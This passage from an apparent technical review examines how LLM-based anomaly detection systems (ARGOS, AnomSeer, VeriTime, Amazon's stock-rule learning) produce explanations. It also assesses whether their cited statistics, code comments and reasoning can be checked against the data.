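where ē is the mean during the event, and b̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation before it. Since the formula is fixed, a checker doesn't have to guess which z-score the model meant.

The agent returns three possible diagnoses, each with a justification that cites the measurements. Nobody has reported checking these citations. Lopes and colleagues call the justifications "sensor-grounded" but leave an expert audit of them to future work, and they warn that the agent's recommended actions may include plausible but false claims. A program could easily check the figures by comparing each one with the list in the prompt.

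The published results are for the agent's verdicts:

- In 191 cases, its first diagnosis was correct 35.1% of the time, and one of its three was correct 63.9% of the time. The leading justification therefore argued for the wrong fault in about two cases out of three, even if all its figures were right.
- In 187 cases, it judged whether a proposed diagnosis was valid. Of the proposals it accepted, 91% were correct, but 80% of all the proposals were correct to begin with. It accepted 67% of the correct ones and 26% of the wrong ones. If half the proposals had been wrong, only about 72% of those it accepted would have been correct.
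- In 611 cases, the researchers removed the true fault from its profiles, and it recognised 89.7% of them as something new. They report no false-alarm rate on known faults, so an agent that always answered "new" would have scored 100%.

An explanation can also mislead when it copies a computed statistic correctly. Many anomalies in this dataset begin just as an underground gauge stops reporting or drops to zero, and the agent often named "telemetry loss" as part of the new fault. A cited drop in pressure may therefore match the data but reflect a broken gauge rather than conditions in the well.

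Percentages can mislead as well, because the system rescales every sensor's readings to run from 0 to 1 before computing them. The 246% temperature spike that Lopes and colleagues mention could be a much smaller percentage rise on the original scale. Z-scores can become absurdly large when a sensor's readings were constant before the event. The system uses a minimum σ of 0.000001 to avoid dividing by zero, so a shift of 0.01 would give a z-score of 10,000.

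An explanation may also cite true figures that had no part in the verdict. Qwen reasons in text before it answers, but the system keeps only the final answer, so an operator can't compare the justification with that reasoning. The list of measurements makes a cited figure's influence easy to test, since an operator can change the figure and run the agent again.

### Running a rule that the model wrote

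*ARGOS* (Gu, Xiong et al., 2025) uses a language model only during training, to write detection rules in Python that then run without it. For one series, the model wrote a rule that flags every value with a z-score above 3. The program calculates the z-score, so the model can't make it up. This rule would not flag the 35 in the ten sensor readings, because the code uses the population standard deviation and gets a z-score of 2.94. A model writing free text could have stated a z-score of 4.6 and flagged the reading.

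The condition in the code itself triggers the alarm, so it is a faithful explanation as well as a checkable one. The code also gives the same answer each time. When Gu and colleagues ran a system that prompts a language model to identify anomalies directly, no two of its ten runs on the same series agreed.

First drafts of the rules were poor. The researchers had the model write 50 rules for each of 19 series in KPI, a public dataset from internet companies. Of these, 4.8% had syntax errors, and the rest had an average F1 of 0.129. Argos improves the rules in a loop:

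1. A "detection agent" receives labelled data and the previous rule. It describes normal and abnormal behaviour in comments, then writes code to match.
2. A "repair agent" handles code that crashes on dummy data. It receives the error message and rewrites the code until it runs.
3. A "review agent" handles rules that do worse than the previous version on separate labelled data. It receives the two scores, the differences in the code and examples that only the older rule labelled correctly. It then revises the rule or restores the old one.
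4. To speed up training, the detection agent can propose five rules at once, and the best one goes on to the next round.

| Method on KPI | F1 |
|---|---|
| First drafts, average | 0.129 |
| LSTMAD, the best deep-learning method | 0.819 |
| Argos rules alone | 0.890 |
| Argos rules combined with LSTMAD | 0.897 |

The repair and review loop accounts for only part of the rise from 0.129, which is an average over all drafts, while the Argos scores take the best of five training runs for each series. In a like-for-like comparison, repair and review multiplied the average F1 by 3.8, which would raise 0.129 to about 0.49. The rest of the gain comes from selecting good rules and, in the last row, from LSTMAD.

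Combining the rules with LSTMAD makes the explanations less complete. One set of rules adds anomalies that LSTMAD missed, and another removes its false alarms. The remaining labels come from LSTMAD, a neural network, so no readable condition explains an alarm that comes only from it. The combination barely raises the average score, but it protects against bad rules. On one series, the rules alone scored 0.67, while LSTMAD and the combination both scored 0.99.

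Comments in the code are still model-written text, and they can misdescribe what the code does. A comment in one Argos rule describes extreme values that last for "more than 10 consecutive points", but the code flags runs of exactly 10. The code also stops one step early, so this rule can never flag the last point in a series. Another comment describes values that differ from the recent mean by over 20%. The code flags values above 1.2 times the mean or below 0.8 times the mean, which works for positive numbers. If the recent mean is −10, however, 1.2 times the mean is −12, so the code would flag a value of −10 even though it equals the mean.

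An engineer should therefore rely on the code as the explanation and check the comment against it. Running the rule on a few test values would expose all three errors. But even correct code doesn't explain why a threshold matters. One rule flags any jump of more than 4,000, a figure the model chose to fit the labelled data. An engineer can tell from this rule what triggered the alarm, but not what went wrong in the service.

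### Amazon's stock rules

Amazon uses learned rules to monitor the stock of individual products. In *LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning*, Zhang and Jain (2026) had several models label plots as normal or anomalous and give reasons. They kept a label only if the majority verdicts of all the models agreed, and people reviewed samples and refined the instructions. A language model then wrote rules from those reasons and from statistics computed by ordinary code, and revised the rules according to whether they raised too many alarms or too few.

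On 10,000 products, the rules had an F1 of 0.920 and took 4.27 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the plots directly, scored 0.960 but took about five hours. Models given the same inputs as Claude had produced the labels, which people then reviewed, so Claude's score mostly shows that it could reproduce those labels and is not an independent measure of accuracy. The rules' score shows how well a few conditions imitate the labels, including any mistakes the reviewers missed.

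The operator does not see the models' original reasons. If a model invented a reason while labelling, the rule writer might still add a useless condition because of it. Testing would probably remove the condition if it lowered F1, but could otherwise leave it in place.

The names of the alarms are a less obvious problem. After training, a language model sorts the conditions into categories such as "Critical Stock-Out Crisis" and "Moderate Stock Pressure" without changing how they work. In Zhang and Jain's examples, a value of at least 50 that is more than ten times the previous one counts as a crisis, and a value of at least 35 with a z-score of at least 5 counts as moderate pressure. A product that rose from 4 to 50 would be in crisis, while one that rose from 40 to 79 could be under moderate pressure. The conditions are faithful reasons for the alarms, but a model added the word "crisis"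 later as an interpretation, which the F1 score does not test.

### Rewarding reasoning that resembles an expert's

AnomSeer uses computed statistics only in training. According to Zhang and colleagues, a program scans each training series for extreme values, changes in trend or cycle, and unusual local patterns. It then runs a statistical test suited to the anomaly's known type and writes up the result, and people polish the wording. One such "expert trace" gives an unusual pattern's z-score as 4.2, above a limit of 3.5, and places the anomaly at positions 897 to 902.

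AnomSeer's traces, like VisAnomReasoner's training explanations, start from the true interval, so they do not record how anyone found the anomaly. But code calculates the figures in AnomSeer's traces, whereas language models wrote VisAnomReasoner's explanations.

During training, the model receives a plot and writes five answers, each with its reasoning. The main reward gives a weight of 0.7 to the location of the anomaly, 0.2 to its type and 0.1 to the format. A second reward measures how closely the reasoning resembles the expert trace:

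1. The model's internal representation turns every token in both texts into a vector.
2. The cost of matching two tokens is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so tokens used in similar ways are cheap to match.
3. An algorithm finds the cheapest way to match the whole of one text to the other. This total cost, W, is called the optimal transport distance.
4. The reward is exp(−W/τ), where τ is a constant. It is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the texts diverge.

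Training compares each answer with the others in its group, so the system converts both rewards into scores above or below the group average. It then subtracts the part of the reasoning score that correlates with the main score, multiplies the rest by 0.3 and adds the result to the main score.

In a simplified group of four answers, suppose the main scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the reasoning scores are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The two sets are uncorrelated, so there is nothing to subtract, and the totals are 1.3, 0.7, −0.7 and −1.3. Training therefore encourages the second answer, which has good detection but poor reasoning, and discourages the third, which has good reasoning but poor detection.

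This reward does not check numbers. "A z-score of 4.2" and "a z-score of 5.8" differ by only a token or two, so swapping them would probably change W very little. The model's input is also a plot of 1,000 values only 805 pixels wide, which is too coarse for an exact z-score. Rewarding the model for resembling text full of exact statistics could even encourage it to invent them. The sample answers that Zhang and colleagues print don't show this, because they give approximate positions and no z-scores. One names three anomalous positions, near 350, 880 and 900, but lists only two intervals. The second interval covers both 880 and 900, so the model may have merged them, in which case the answer is consistent.

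AnomSeer does improve detection. The table gives average affinity F1, which gives credit for near misses, on a test set of artificial series.

| Model | Affinity F1 | Correct anomaly type |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 12.6% |
| TimeMaster, 3 billion parameters | 71.9% | 57.9% |
| AnomSeer, 3 billion parameters | 79.3% | 62.8% |
| AnomSeer, 7 billion parameters | 84.4% | 65.0% |

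The larger AnomSeer model scored well on locating anomalies but misclassified their type in 35% of cases. Some correctly located anomalies therefore probably have the wrong description, such as an unusual point described as a change in trend.

The computed traces seem to contribute to the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with reasoning written by GPT-4o, the smaller model's average fell from 79.3% to about 75%. Training without a reasoning reward gave about 73%. With GPT-4o's reasoning, the score fell most, from 58.9% to 49.8%, for changes in frequency, where a rough look at the plot is least likely to be enough. But if GPT-4o wrote its reasoning without knowing the answers, some of the gap could come from wrong conclusions instead of missing statistics.

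There is much less evidence about the explanations themselves. After training, the model used "timestamp", "intervals" and "amplitude" more often and "sudden" and "change" less, and its reasoning resembled the expert traces more closely. Zhang and colleagues call the reasoning "verifiable", but they do not report how many of its claims were true or test whether the verdict depended on them.

### Checking individual steps

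In *Time Series Reasoning via Process-Verifiable Thinking Data Synthesis and Scheduling*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) reward specific reasoning steps instead of overall resemblance. For their method, VeriTime, they had DeepSeek-R1 answer questions about time series in six steps: identify the task, pick out the important patterns, analyse the relevant stretches, give a first answer, reconsider it and summarise. They kept its reasoning only if the final answer was correct, and extracted labels for the steps that a program could check.

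| What the program checks | Highest reward |
|---|---|
| Required format and suitable length | 4 |
| Final answer | 5 |
| Understanding of the task | 1 |
| Names of important patterns | 2 |
| First answer | 2 |
| Answer after reconsidering | 1 |

The program does not score the third step, the analysis of the data, because Zhou and colleagues wanted to leave the model free to explore. A model would quote neighbouring values or compare averages in this step, so an answer could contain several invented values there and still earn all 15 points.

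VeriTime raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77.8% to 91.1%, and Qwen2.5-3B's from 26.7% to 90.6%, on questions about whether a described behaviour was anomalous. The same models reached 89.4% and 91.7% when trained on answers without the step-by-step reasoning, so the reasoning made little difference to the verdicts. It helped more on questions that required counting events or other calculations, where Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 68.6%.

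The checks on individual steps provide some evidence about the reasons. The trained Qwen2.5-3B identified the important patterns correctly 65.2% of the time, compared with 45.0% after a brief initial round of training. Its final accuracy on the three types of question in this part of the study was 82.9%. If the 65.2% covers all three types, at least 17.7% of its answers were correct even though it failed the pattern step. Some of these failures may be harmless, because the program compares the wording with a list and could reject a valid pattern that DeepSeek-R1 hadn't mentioned.

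Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B rate samples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For the questions set in invented scenarios, which include the anomaly questions, average ratings for logical coherence ranged from 4.31 to 4.70 out of 5. These ratings cover only training examples in which the reasoning had led to the right answer, not what the smaller models wrote after learning from them.

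If the model had to list the readings it relied on, a program could also check the third step and withhold points for invented values. A model could still earn the points by copying true values that had nothing to do with its verdict.
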